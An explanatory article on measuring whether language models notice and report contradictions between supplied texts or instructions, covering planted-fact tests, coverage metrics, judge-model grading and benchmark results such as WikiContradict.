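# Measuring whether a language model acknowledges conflicting inputs

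## What it means to acknowledge a conflict between inputs

A large language model writes its answer from a prompt, which often contains several inputs, such as the user's question, instructions from the application's developer, and documents from a search. An input conflict arises when two of them cannot both be true or cannot both be followed. For example, a travel guide in the prompt may give 1931 as the year a bridge opened, while a newspaper article gives 1934. Or the prompt may contain one instruction to give advice in the buyer's interest and another to give advice in the seller's. The model can report both inputs, go along with one and omit the other, or miss both. Evaluators measure how often each of these happens and whether the model tends to favor one type of input.

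Such conflicts occur in ordinary use. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, found that as many as 25% of unambiguous factual questions return conflicting texts on Google Search. Conflicting texts can reach a model through retrieval-augmented generation, a common design for AI assistants in which a search component fetches documents relevant to the user's question and places them in the prompt. The model then answers from those documents as well as from what it learned in training. Many tests of conflict handling imitate this arrangement, except that the evaluator picks or writes the documents and so knows in advance where they conflict.

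### Three kinds of conflict

The usual terms come from *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey that sorts conflicts by where the two pieces of information are. Two texts in the prompt can contradict each other (an inter-context conflict), or a text in the prompt can contradict what the model learned in training (a context-memory conflict). The survey also has a category for models whose learned knowledge is inconsistent, so that rewording a question changes the answer. That category can be left aside here because it doesn't involve a clash between two inputs.

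The survey's scheme omits conflicting instructions, presumably because an instruction is neither true nor false. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) studies them by giving a model two opposing roles in one prompt, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeker and risk-avoider, with equal authority and no rule for settling disputes. If one instruction outranked the other, the evaluator could check whether the model obeyed the higher one. Because the two rank equally, neither is the correct one to follow, and the evaluator can measure only whether the model tells the user about the conflict and which role its answer favours.

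The measures described here cover conflicts between two texts or between two instructions. Conflicts with the model's training matter here only because they can introduce measurement error in two places.

A model's prior knowledge can distort its choice between conflicting texts. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of a model that has learned that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services and then reads a text that names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. If the prompt also contains a text that still names Jassy, the model has a reason to prefer that text regardless of how the two are written or where they come from. Liu and Roth cite evidence that models tend to favour retrieved information that agrees with what they have already learned. One way to avoid this problem is to invent the facts. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, asked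 for the capital of "Xaltruvia" and offered three made-up names that had no hits on Google. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, kept real questions but added a closed-book control, in which they asked the model the same questions without any documents to find the cases where it could have answered from memory.

Evaluators often use a second language model, called a judge model, to label the first model's answers. *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen* (2025) reports that a judge's own knowledge systematically biases its verdicts.

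Two texts can differ without conflicting. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) asked annotators whether one person could plausibly agree with all the answers at once. "April 1912" and "Wednesday 10th April 1912" are clearly compatible as dates for the Titanic's departure. The question of when Toyota "first came" is harder. Search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look contradictory, but the full articles show that the dates refer to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the first car releases. An evaluator who worked from the snippets would have recorded a conflict that didn't exist and then faulted the model for not reporting it.

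Genuine conflicts also vary in type. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes six types, including misinformation, texts from different times and differences of perspective. Whether a model should always report both sides is a separate question. The word "memory" does not always refer to what a model learned in training. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with clashes between an AI agent's stored memory and its procedural skills, and classifies them as conflicts within the prompt.

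### Four outcomes, and three things an answer can do

Take the bridge again. Side A is the travel guide's 1931 and side B is the newspaper's 1934. (A side is what one of the two conflicting inputs says or asks for.) The user asks when the bridge opened, and the answer falls into one of four groups:

- Both sides: "The guide gives 1931 and the newspaper gives 1934."
- Only A: "The bridge opened in 1931."
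- Only B: "The bridge opened in 1934."
- Neither: "The documents do not give an opening date."

Coverage is the share of responses that mention both sides. One-sided answers are grouped as "only A" or "only B". The groups are much the same when instructions conflict, except that the model follows a side instead of stating it.

Counting answers that give neither side together with the other failures loses information. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, put two contradictory sentences into collections of news articles and asked each model 2,400 questions about them. With collections of about 1,000 words, the model Yi-1.5-9B gave 2,365 one-sided answers, 3 that named both sides and 32 that named neither. With about 25,000 words, it gave 1,084 one-sided answers, none that named both sides and 1,316 that named neither. An evaluator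 who tracked only one-sided answers might have mistaken the drop for progress, when the model had stopped finding either sentence.

The "both" group needs splitting as well, because an answer can do three separate things with a conflict. It can mention both sides. It can state that they disagree, which is what acknowledgment means here. And it can resolve the conflict by choosing a side. These come apart more easily than one might expect, as some invented answers show:

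| Invented answer | Mentions both sides | States that they disagree | Chooses a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | No | No | A |
| "The bridge opened in 1931 and 1934." | Yes | No | No |
| "The documents contradict each other on the date." | No | Yes | No |
| "The guide gives 1931 and the newspaper 1934; they cannot both be right." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The two dates conflict, 1931 against 1934, but I would trust the newspaper's 1934." | Yes | Yes | B |

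Published studies define acknowledgement differently. Östling and Kurfalı sort answers automatically by whether both names appear, and treat an answer with both as a sign that the model detected the conflict. They concede that a model could in theory report a conflict without naming the alternatives, as in the third row of the table, but they found no such answer when they read outputs by hand. Their earlier study used the labels "single", "mixed" and "refused", and "refused" covered both expressions of uncertainty and claims that the information was unavailable. That scheme would probably give the same label to "the documents contradict each other on the date" and "the documents do not give an opening date", although only the first would alert a reader to the conflict.

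Lee and colleagues code acknowledgment of a conflict separately from its resolution. They count an acknowledgment as explicit if the model says it cannot fully satisfy both roles, and implicit if it only notes some tension. Across five small and mid-size models, 22% of responses were explicit, 36% were implicit and 42% contained no acknowledgment. The acknowledgment rate is therefore 22% or 58%, depending on whether implicit acknowledgments count.

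It also matters whether the answer takes a side after naming the conflict. Assefa and Cho gave Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, pairs of contradictory documents and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. By their broad definition, which includes answers that name the contradiction and then take a side, the model disclosed the conflict in 35.3% of cases. By their strict definition, which requires the answer to leave the matter open, it did so in 22.4%. It seems odd to count answers that name the conflict and then take a side as failures, since a user who reads "the two dates conflict, but I would trust the newspaper" has the information needed to check. But these answers do favor one document, so researchers who pool them with unresolved answers cannot tell whether the model's choices lean one way.

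### Why one measure is not enough

Suppose an evaluator collects 100 answers from each of two models. For each model, 20 answers mention both sides, 10 mention neither, and 70 mention only one.

| | Both sides | Neither | Only A | Only B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 35 | 20% |
| Model 2 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 20% |

Both models have the same coverage, but a user of Model 2 will see side A alone six times as often as side B alone. If A is the English-language document in every prompt, for example, the user will rarely see the Russian document's content without the English document's. An imbalance among one-sided answers that is larger than chance would produce is a directional preference, and coverage cannot detect it.

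A model can also have no overall lean and still fail to acknowledge any conflict it meets, if it never mentions both sides and its one-sided answers split 50 to 50. Even the balanced split of Model 1 may be misleading, because opposite leanings can cancel out. When Lee and colleagues pooled the responses in which one role dominated, the two roles split almost evenly, 52% to 48%. Within the buyer-and-seller prompts, however, the buyer dominated 48% of all responses and the seller 14%.

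Interpreting the 60 to 10 result is harder. If A was the English document, the result could reflect a preference for English, but A may also have won for another reason that happened to coincide with the language.

A model may follow one input over another because that input states the fact to which the model already assigns a higher probability. That fact need not be true or even familiar. Among the names Kurfalı and Östling invented, Llama-3.1-8B tended to avoid "Zequarith" while Qwen2.5-3B favoured it, and such preferences could change with the subject of the question.

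A model may favor one of two conflicting inputs because of its position. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports a consistent bias towards earlier evidence, but Kurfalı and Östling found that whether later statements had an advantage depended on the model and on how the statements were spread through the text. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for the effect of coming first by just subtracting a fixed amount.

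Alternatively, the input the model followed may have come from a source it favours. *The Underlying Logic of Language Models*, a Heidelberg University talk abstract, describes a consistent hierarchy in which models treat some sources as more credible than others.

These explanations can be hard to tell apart in real test sets as well as invented ones. In the items that Assefa and Cho used, the first document always held the original answer and the second held the conflicting one. A model might have picked the first document because it was true, because it matched the model's memory, or because it came first, and the tally would be the same in each case. To separate these explanations, they reran the items with the documents in reverse order. A general version of this remedy is the swapped pair, two prompts that are identical except that the attribute under test moves from one input to the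 other.

### Conflict blindness

Kurfalı (2026) named the most common way of failing these tests "conflict blindness", the tendency to ignore a contradiction in the supplied texts and return one confident answer. The name comes from *Conflict Blindness*, a seminar talk at Gothenburg University on 3 June about joint work with Östling.

In the slides for *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı distinguishes conflict blindness from hallucination. A model hallucinates if it dates the bridge to 1952 when no document in the context gives that year. If it answers 1931 without mentioning the conflict, the answer is conflict-blind but still has support in the context. A user who checks it will find 1931 in the travel guide, but won't find the newspaper's conflicting date without reading the other documents.

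Many automatic checks miss conflict blindness. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that makes six claims. Some of the supplied documents support four of these claims, while other documents contradict the same four. A factuality check that accepts a claim as soon as any one document supports it would give this answer a perfect score.

A model may detect a conflict without mentioning it, so "blindness" may be the wrong word. When Lee and colleagues asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, their models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses, compared with 22% that did so explicitly during a task. Assefa and Cho likewise treat registering a disagreement, choosing a source and disclosing the disagreement as separate events, and in Qwen 0.8B they found that the choice and the disclosure were easiest to read from different layers of the network.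 Kurfalı leaves the cause open. A model may never represent the conflict, may represent it early and lose it later, or may retain it while repetition, position, wording or language still determines the answer.

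## Counting answers that name both sides of a planted contradiction

Coverage is easiest to measure when the evaluator wrote the contradiction. The usual method adapts the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Gregory Kamradt introduced in 2023 to check whether a model can find one sentence in a long document. In one version, the sentence says the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the model passes if it repeats the advice. To study conflicts, the evaluator plants two incompatible sentences instead of one.

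### The planted-fact design

The design has four steps. The example below comes from Östling and Kurfalı, who made up a band called Cinderfax.

1. Invent a subject and at least two incompatible facts about it. Cinderfax's original lead vocalist is John Delcroft in one sentence and John Quellman in another. Östling and Kurfalı had GPT-5 generate the names and then searched the web to confirm that they were very rare or unused, so a model could hardly have learned the answer in training.
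2. Insert the sentences at different places in a long, real text. In one news article the Cinderfax singer praises the picture on an album cover. In another he calls a country musician's early death a tragic loss. Both sentences give his name in passing, much as a news report would.
3. Ask an ordinary question, such as who the band's original lead vocalist was, without hinting that the text contains a conflict.
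4. Search the answer for each surname.

The search needs no judge model and no human reader, so researchers can afford thousands of answers per model. It yields three counts: answers with both names (B), with one name (O) and with neither (N). Coverage is then

Coverage = B / (B + O + N)

Coverage is a share of all responses, so answers that name neither side stay in the denominator. An evaluator could also leave them out and compute B / (B + O), where B is the number of answers that name both sides and O is the number that name only one. If 10 of 100 answers name both sides, 40 name one and 50 name neither, coverage is 10% and the alternative gives 20%. The 10% figure is closer to what a user would experience, but the 20% figure is closer to how the model treats a conflict, since it excludes answers in which the model apparently found nothing. Readers can compute either figure if a study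 reports all three counts.

### Three invented names in Wikipedia articles

Kurfalı and Östling planted three incompatible facts in each text. The names Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith competed to be the capital of Xaltruvia, the treaty that resolved the Xaltruvian conflict, or the genus of an organism called Xaltruvia. Each text was an excerpt of about 5,000 words from a long Wikipedia article. Besides rotating the names and questions, they varied four things:

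- Repetition: a name appeared once, twice or five times.
- Position: a name came first, second or third.
- Layout: the sentences stood next to each other or 5% of the text apart, near the beginning, middle or end. In a seventh layout they stood at 25%, 50% and 75% of the text.
- Topic: the article either matched the question (an article on capital cities for the question about the capital) or had nothing to do with it (one on the 2012 Formula One season).

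This produced 1,764 configurations, according to Kurfalı's slides. The table gives the share of each kind of answer for the ten models that went through the full experiment.

| Model | More than one name | Refused | One name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.7% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.6% | 5.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2% | 0.9% | 76.9% |
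| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6% | 9.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7% | 0% | 88.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.3% | 0.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.4% | 0.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3.0% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 1.1% | 98.2% |
| Average | 14.2% | 3.1% | 82.6% |

When a contradiction has three sides, this scheme puts an answer that gives only two of the names in the same column as an answer that gives all three. The "more than one name" count is therefore an upper limit on the number of answers that cover every side.

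Kurfalı and Östling write in their abstract that models "almost always fail to signal uncertainty". That fits Gemma-2-9B, but it seems too strong for Qwen2.5-32B, which gave several names or refused in 35.4% of its answers. Even when Qwen2.5-32B did discuss the conflict, its reasoning could depend on how the text was arranged. Kurfalı and Östling show two of its answers about the same document, arranged differently. One gave priority to the latest statement and the other to the most frequent one.

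Two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did much better in a trial with the first 50 texts. They consistently noticed the contradiction and typically refused to commit to one answer. Kurfalı and Östling left both out of the full experiment, partly because of the cost. The averages in the table therefore exclude the two models that handled conflicts best, so 82.6% is not a reliable guide to how commercial models typically performed in 2025.

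### What tips the choice between the names

Kurfalı and Östling relied mainly on probabilities rather than written answers to find out why models chose one name over the others. For the eight open models, they computed how likely each model was to produce each name as its answer and counted the most likely name as the model's choice. This method has the advantage of giving a choice for every text, but for the same reason it cannot measure acknowledgment.

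They then fitted a regression for each model to estimate how repetition, position and the other factors changed a name's odds of winning. They report each effect as an odds ratio, where 5 means the odds are five times those in the reference condition. In that condition, the name appears once, in first position, and all three sentences are together at the start of an unrelated text.

Repetition had the most consistent effect. Stating a name five times multiplied its odds of being chosen by 63.05 in Llama-3.1-8B, 25.89 in Gemma-2-9B and 2.34 in Llama-3.3-70B. If the three names were otherwise equally likely and the other two appeared once each, Llama-3.1-8B would choose the repeated name about 97% of the time (63.05 out of 65.05) and Llama-3.3-70B about 54% of the time. In Qwen2.5, the multiplier was 21.19 for the 3B model, 5.64 for the 7B and 8.00 for the 32B, so the effect didn't shrink steadily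 with model size.

The article's topic changed how much repetition helped. When the article matched the question, the effect of fivefold repetition fell from 25.89 to about 8 in Gemma-2-9B but rose from 2.34 to about 5 in Llama-3.3-70B.

Recency is the weakest of the claims. The abstract lists it among the "strong and consistent biases", but in the results section Kurfalı and Östling write that the patterns do not suggest a general recency effect, and their numbers support this. In the reference layout, the third name had 6.23 times the odds of the first in Qwen2.5-32B, but 0.12 times in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving the sentences to the end of the text, 5% apart, multiplied the Llama figure by 114.27, to odds of nearly 14 to 1 in favour of the third name. Gemma-2-27B chose the last name 96% of the time in that layout, while Qwen2.5-7B showed little preference for any position.

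The effect of position also depends on how one measures the choice. In Gemma-2-9B, the third name had 0.12 times the odds of the first when measured by probability, but 51.36 times the odds among written answers that gave one name. Kurfalı and Östling conclude that the two methods generally agree on the direction of effects, which is true for repetition but hard to say for position. Across the eight open models, the two methods picked the same name in 67.9% of cases, so an evaluator who cares about what users read should probably test for a preference in the written answers.

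The models sometimes strongly preferred certain invented names. On a question about a capital city, Llama-3.1-8B gave Zequarith 0.08 times the odds of Dralveth. For Qwen2.5-32B, the same ratio was 0.36 for the capital but about 1.5 for the genus. An evaluator who always assigned Dralveth to side A and Zequarith to side B would have measured a preference for side A that came from the spelling of the names.

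Further tests on four of the models used a second set of invented names, questions about economics and sport, and real countries as rival winners of the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest. In each test, stating a name five times raised its odds by a factor of 4.67 to 56.09. Repetition is therefore the first thing to hold constant in a planted-fact test, most simply by stating each side once.

### Two names in multilingual news

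Östling and Kurfalı stated each side of the contradiction once. They built collections of about 1,000 to 25,000 English words from up to 34 news articles from Wikinews, ProPublica and Democracy Now!, and machine-translated them into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Each text mixed two of the five languages, with one planted sentence in each language, because they mainly wanted to see whether models prefer one language over another. The questions were about a singer, a newspaper editor, a company's chief executive and an organisation's chairman.

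The 480 texts cover every combination of four kinds of question, six ordered pairs of surnames, ten pairs of languages and two ways of assigning the languages. Östling and Kurfalı asked about each text in all five languages, which gives 2,400 queries per model at each length.

| Model | Both, 1,000 words | Neither | One | Both, 25,000 words | Neither | One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 14 | 0 | 2,386 | 0 | 178 | 2,222 |
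| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 22 | 2,356 | 0 | 676 | 1,724 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 49 | 2,342 | 0 | 41 | 2,359 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 13 | 2 | 2,385 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 0 | 2,377 | 12 | 0 | 2,388 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1 | 2 | 2,397 | 0 | 6 | 2,394 |
| Command R7B | 4 | 16 | 2,380 | 0 | 52 | 2,348 |
| Ministral-8B | 0 | 22 | 2,378 | 0 | 70 | 2,330 |
| Mistral-NeMo | 0 | 28 | 2,372 | 0 | 1,061 | 1,339 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | 9 | 2,391 | 2 | 773 | 1,625 |
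| Qwen3-4B | 9 | 75 | 2,316 | 0 | 203 | 2,197 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 32 | 2,365 | 0 | 1,316 | 1,084 |

No model reached 1% coverage at either length. GPT-5.2 named both people in 0 of its 2,400 answers at 1,000 words and in 13 (0.5%) at 25,000 words. Coverage was also low in texts written in a single language, so mixing languages does not explain the result. Each model answered 600 questions per length on these texts, and the highest coverage was 3.5%, from Gemma-3-27B at 1,000 words.

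These rates are far below those of the 2025 study, and GPT-5.2 apparently did worse than the older GPT-4o, but the two studies are not directly comparable because the 2026 prompt limited answers to the full name, which lowers coverage. Östling and Kurfalı also ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting, and they warn that the results may not hold for the best models at full effort.

### Retrieval failures among the one-sided answers

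The "neither" column follows a different pattern from the other two. As the prompt grew from 1,000 to 25,000 words, the count rose from 28 to 1,061 for Mistral-NeMo and from 9 to 773 for GLM-4-9B, but fell slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 49 to 41. Reducing these retrieval failures requires a better search component or a shorter prompt, but neither change would make a model more likely to report a conflict it has found.

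Some one-sided answers are also retrieval failures. A model that finds Delcroft's sentence but misses Quellman's will answer "Delcroft" without having seen the conflict. As a rough estimate, if a model finds each sentence independently with probability r, it finds neither with probability (1 − r)² and exactly one with probability 2r(1 − r).

Yi-1.5-9B at 25,000 words named neither person in 1,316 of 2,400 answers, which puts r at about 0.26. By that estimate, the model found exactly one sentence in about 920 cases and both in about 160, so most of its 1,084 one-sided answers would be retrieval failures. GPT-5.2 named neither person in two answers. By the same calculation, it missed a sentence in about 135 of its 2,385 one-sided answers, and in the other 2,250 or so it found both names but gave only one.

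The assumptions are crude. The retrieval share would be even larger if a model finds sentences in one language more easily than in another, and smaller if failures tend to come in pairs. A conflict-free control gives more direct evidence. Östling and Kurfalı ran one with single-language texts of 25,000 words in which both planted sentences gave the same surname. The three GPT-5 models found the name in all 12 attempts for every combination of languages. With an English question, Yi-1.5-9B found it in all 12 English texts and in none of the 12 Russian ones.

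Even this control is lenient, because a model that missed one sentence could still read the surname in the other. Planting one sentence at a time would show how often the model finds each one.

### When string matching gives the wrong label

The rule that an answer acknowledges the conflict if it gives both names can count answers that don't acknowledge it and miss answers that do, as these invented answers to the Cinderfax question show.

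| Invented answer | Label | Does it report a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| "John Delcroft and John Quellman, who shared the role." | Both | No |
| "John Delcroft. John Quellman was a critic who wrote about the band." | Both | No |
| "John Delcroft, though another article names someone else." | One | Yes |
| "The articles give two different names for the singer." | Neither | Yes |
| "Джон Делкрофт" | Neither | No |

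The first two answers raise coverage without acknowledging the contradiction. In the first, the model explains it away by inventing a second singer, which is arguably worse than leaving a name out. The third and fourth answers alert the reader to the conflict but don't count toward coverage. The last answer names only one side, but the model wrote Delcroft in Cyrillic letters, so a search for the Latin spelling would count the answer as a retrieval failure.

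Östling and Kurfalı do not say how many outputs they read in the manual check that found no exceptions. The number matters because coverage is so low. If they read 100 one-name answers and found no mention of a conflict, the true share of such mentions could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), several times the coverage of any model in the multilingual table.

Still, the rule is probably safe in this experiment. A model that follows the instruction to give only a full name won't add that the articles disagree or invent a second singer. The rule would be riskier with open-ended answers, so an evaluator there should read a random sample from each of the three groups.

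### Models told to look for contradictions

Models find far more contradictions when the prompt tells them to look. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, had financial experts insert one inconsistency into each of 375 documents, mostly financial reports and economic analyses. In one example, free cash is $32,813,163 in the text and $38,813,163 in the table next to it. Half of the documents were longer than 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

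The model was prompted to find any contradictions or inconsistencies, reason before answering, and return a list with quoted passages and explanations. A judge model, GPT-4.1, then checked whether the list contained the inserted error. Its verdicts on 200 responses agreed almost perfectly with those of human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

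GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and o3-mini 19%. GPT-5 found 87% of those in labour statistics reports, which averaged about 10,000 tokens, and 43% of those in municipal bond disclosures, which averaged about 123,000. The newer GPT-5.5 found 76% overall, according to *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), an update from Kensho, where Lovering and colleagues work.

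GPT-5's 64% and GPT-5.2's 0.5% are compatible because they measure different things. GPT-5 found 64% of known errors when asked to find them, while GPT-5.2 mentioned both sides of a contradiction in 0.5% of its answers when the user wanted a name. A proofreading tool needs the first ability, but someone who asks a chatbot about a bridge or a band depends on the second, because they have no reason to suspect a conflict and won't ask the model to look for one.

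False alarms also count differently. A model that returns a list can include doubtful items without lowering the share of errors it finds. When experts graded a sample of GPT-5's other suggestions, they judged just over half to be real inconsistencies. In the planted-fact design, a model gives only one answer, and an unfounded warning about a conflict would count against that answer.

The instruction to search may not be the only cause of the gap. Lovering and colleagues also used different documents and asked for careful reasoning. Their errors included wrong totals and references to the wrong table, which are not always clashes between two plain statements. To isolate the instruction's effect, an evaluator would have to give the same model the same planted texts twice, once with the ordinary question and once with a request to look for contradictions.

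Lovering and colleagues describe Kurfalı and Östling as "finding that models frequently detect the conflict". That description fits the 50-text trial with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in the full experiment 82.6% of answers gave a single name.

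## Grading answers to contradictions found in real texts

When an evaluator plants a contradiction between two rare surnames, searching for those names is enough to label most answers. Contradictions that already exist in real texts are harder to grade. The two sides may be "yes" and "no", or one passage may give a total that the reader can only check by subtracting figures in the other. Models also paraphrase. String matching therefore fails, and people or judge models have to read the answers. They need a rule for what counts as a good answer, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

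### Contradictions that Wikipedia editors flagged

Wikipedia's editors mark problem passages with tags such as "inconsistent" and "self-contradictory". In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) used these tags to build a test. They checked 261 tags and judged only 130 valid, which suggests that many apparent contradictions disappear on a closer look. From the valid tags they wrote 253 items, each with a question, two passages and the answer that each passage supports. The work took about half an hour per tag on average.

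Some of the contradictions are explicit. For example, one passage in the article on Chartreuse says that three monks know the liqueur's recipe, and another says two. Implicit contradictions make up 36% of the items. For example, one passage on the sinking of the Lusitania gives 761 survivors, while the other says that 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard died, which leaves 764. Neither passage states the 764 figure, so a model has to do the subtraction to detect the contradiction.

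Editors have probably tagged only a small part of the contradictions in Wikipedia. *WikiContradict* started from about 1,200 tagged articles, while *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may favour certain kinds of contradiction.

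### What counts as a correct answer

Graders gave each answer one of three marks. A "correct" answer to a two-passage question gives both passages' answers, makes clear that they contradict each other, and doesn't favor either. The table shows how the rules apply to some invented answers about the monks.

| Invented answer | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "One passage says three monks and the other says two." | Correct | Gives both and shows the contradiction |
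| "Two monks." | Partially correct | Gives one side |
| "The passages disagree, but three is probably right." | Partially correct | Gives a preference |
| "Three monks know it, and two monks know it." | Incorrect | Treats both as true |
| "The passages disagree about the number." | Incorrect | Gives neither number |

"Partially correct" therefore covers both an answer that hides the conflict and one that reports it and then takes a side. "Incorrect" covers both an answer that finds nothing and one that repeats both sides without pointing out the conflict. Coverage can't be calculated from the published grades, because an answer that mentions both sides can receive any of the three.

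Answers in the middle category can contradict themselves. Stanford AIMS Lab's *WikiContradict* page reproduces answers to a question about a valley that has four small towns according to one passage and three according to the other. Mistral-7B answered three on the grounds that Mitta Mitta was a river, not a town, but then listed Mitta Mitta as one of the three towns.

### Scores with one passage and with two

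People graded five models' answers to 48 of the items. The columns below give the percentage of correct answers, and the last column also counts partially correct ones.

| Model | First passage only | Second passage only | Both passages | Both, told to reflect contradictions | Both passages, correct or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92.7 | 82.9 | 2.1 | 20.8 | 89.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 97.6 | 92.7 | 4.2 | 14.6 | 95.9 |
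| Llama-2-70B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 4.2 | 22.9 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 95.1 | 92.7 | 10.4 | 43.8 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.6 | 87.8 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 91.7 |

The models could read either passage on its own, so poor reading doesn't explain why their scores collapsed when both were present. The last column shows how much the scores depend on the grading rule. If the rule had accepted any one of the listed answers, as an ordinary question-answering test might, every model would have scored about 90% or more, and Llama-2-70B, which scored 4.2% under the strict rule, would have come first.

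With 48 items, each answer counts for about two percentage points. Mistral-7B's 2.1% is one answer, and GPT-4's rise from 6.3% to 10.4% is from three answers to five.

The instruction in the fifth column asked for a response that reflected the whole context, even if that meant including contradictory information. It helped Llama-3-70B most, mainly on explicit conflicts, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. On implicit conflicts its score rose from 5.9% to 17.6%, or from one answer to three, presumably because an instruction to report contradictions can't help much if the model hasn't done the arithmetic needed to find them.

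These scores are outdated. All five models are from 2024 or earlier, and there seem to be no newer results on the same test. Stanford AIMS Lab still lists the same five. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) uses the 1,200 human-graded answers for another purpose, to check automatic measures of how complete an answer is. The grades are likely to stay useful for that purpose long after the models' scores stop being relevant.

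### Finding conflicts that aren't there

Hou and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the passages contradicted each other on the question. As a conflict-free control, they corrected the passages by hand to make them agree and asked again. The control results considerably change how the models' first answers should be interpreted.

| Model | Found the contradiction (%) | Confirmed that there was none (%) | Sum minus 100 |
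|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35.4 | 66.7 | 2.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.2 | 83.3 | −12.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 76.6 | 12.8 | −10.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.1 | 47.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.6 | 43.8 | 33.4 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, is a simple correction for a model's general tendency to say yes. A model that always reported a contradiction would score 0, as would one that never did. Llama-2-70B scores almost as well as Llama-3-70B in the first column, but it also reported contradictions in most of the passages that had none. Even GPT-4 recognized fewer than half of the consistent pairs as consistent, and Hou and colleagues describe models making up reasons why two agreeing passages conflict. The figures are approximate because graders marked some answers partially correct and only one person graded each answer.

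When the models only had to answer the question from the corrected passages, they got 85% to 90% right. False alarms seem to come largely from asking a model to look for contradictions, which is a reason to run the control with the same prompt as the test.

In another control, Hou and colleagues swapped the order of the two passages. The grades stayed similar, and they concluded that the models had no position bias. But similar grades don't rule out position bias, because a model that always answered from the first passage would receive "partially correct" in either order. To detect the bias, a grader would have to record which of the two answers the model gave.

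### How far graders agree

Two trained graders, who had written the grading rules, independently graded each of 1,375 answers in the main experiment. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 across the five prompts. It was apparently lowest, at 0.58 and 0.67, for the prompts with two contradictory passages, which produced the answers the test was built to measure. (This is uncertain because the paper numbers its prompts from 1 in most places but seems to count from 0 when it lists the kappas.) The graders settled their disagreements afterwards and dropped 7 of the original 55 items because the contradiction was not clear enough.

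Human grading on this scale is expensive, so Hou and colleagues had judge models grade the 240 answers to the prompt that asks for contradictions. Llama-3-70B, with a few worked examples in its prompt, matched the human grade 85.4% of the time. But a judge that graded every answer "partially correct" would have matched about 70% of the time. The judge's kappa, reconstructed from its published precision and recall, is about 0.70. That is close to the 0.67 that two people apparently reached on the same prompt, so on average the judge agreed with the final human grades about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

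However, the judge was too lenient with one of the five models, Mistral-7B. It marked 39.6% of that model's answers correct, while people marked 20.8% correct. For the other four models, the judge's share was within about two points of the human share. Mistral often gave both answers and then explained why one was wrong. The grading rules treat that as a preference, which is only partially correct, but the judge tended to accept it as correct. When Hou and colleagues used this judge to grade all 253 items, Mistral-7B came first with 50.6%, ahead of Llama-3-70B with 45.8%. They warn that the Mistral figure is probably too high.

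A judge can also reward an answer for its layout. *ConflictRAG* (2026) presents a system that adds notes about conflicts to its answers. To check for this effect, its evaluators removed the notes and had the answers graded again, and judged correctness fell by 2.2% to 2.5%. An evaluator who compares differently formatted answers could run the same check. They should in any case compare the judge's grades with human grades separately for each model, since one overall agreement figure would not have shown what happened with Mistral.

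The 48 items that people graded may not represent the rest well either. The same judge, with the same prompt, marked 16.7% of Mixtral's answers correct on those 48 and 37.9% on the full set, a difference too large to be due to chance.

### People who share a name

A question can have several defensible answers even when every text is correct. In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) built the WhoQA test from Wikipedia text about people and things that share a name. For a question about George Washington's occupation, the supplied texts may describe a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. The test has 5,152 questions, each with two to eight distinct answers and an average of 3.25. Two annotators checked that each supporting text contained its answer.

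All these texts can be true at once, so strictly speaking they aren't input conflicts. But they look contradictory to a model that treats "George Washington" as one person, and to a user who knows only the name.

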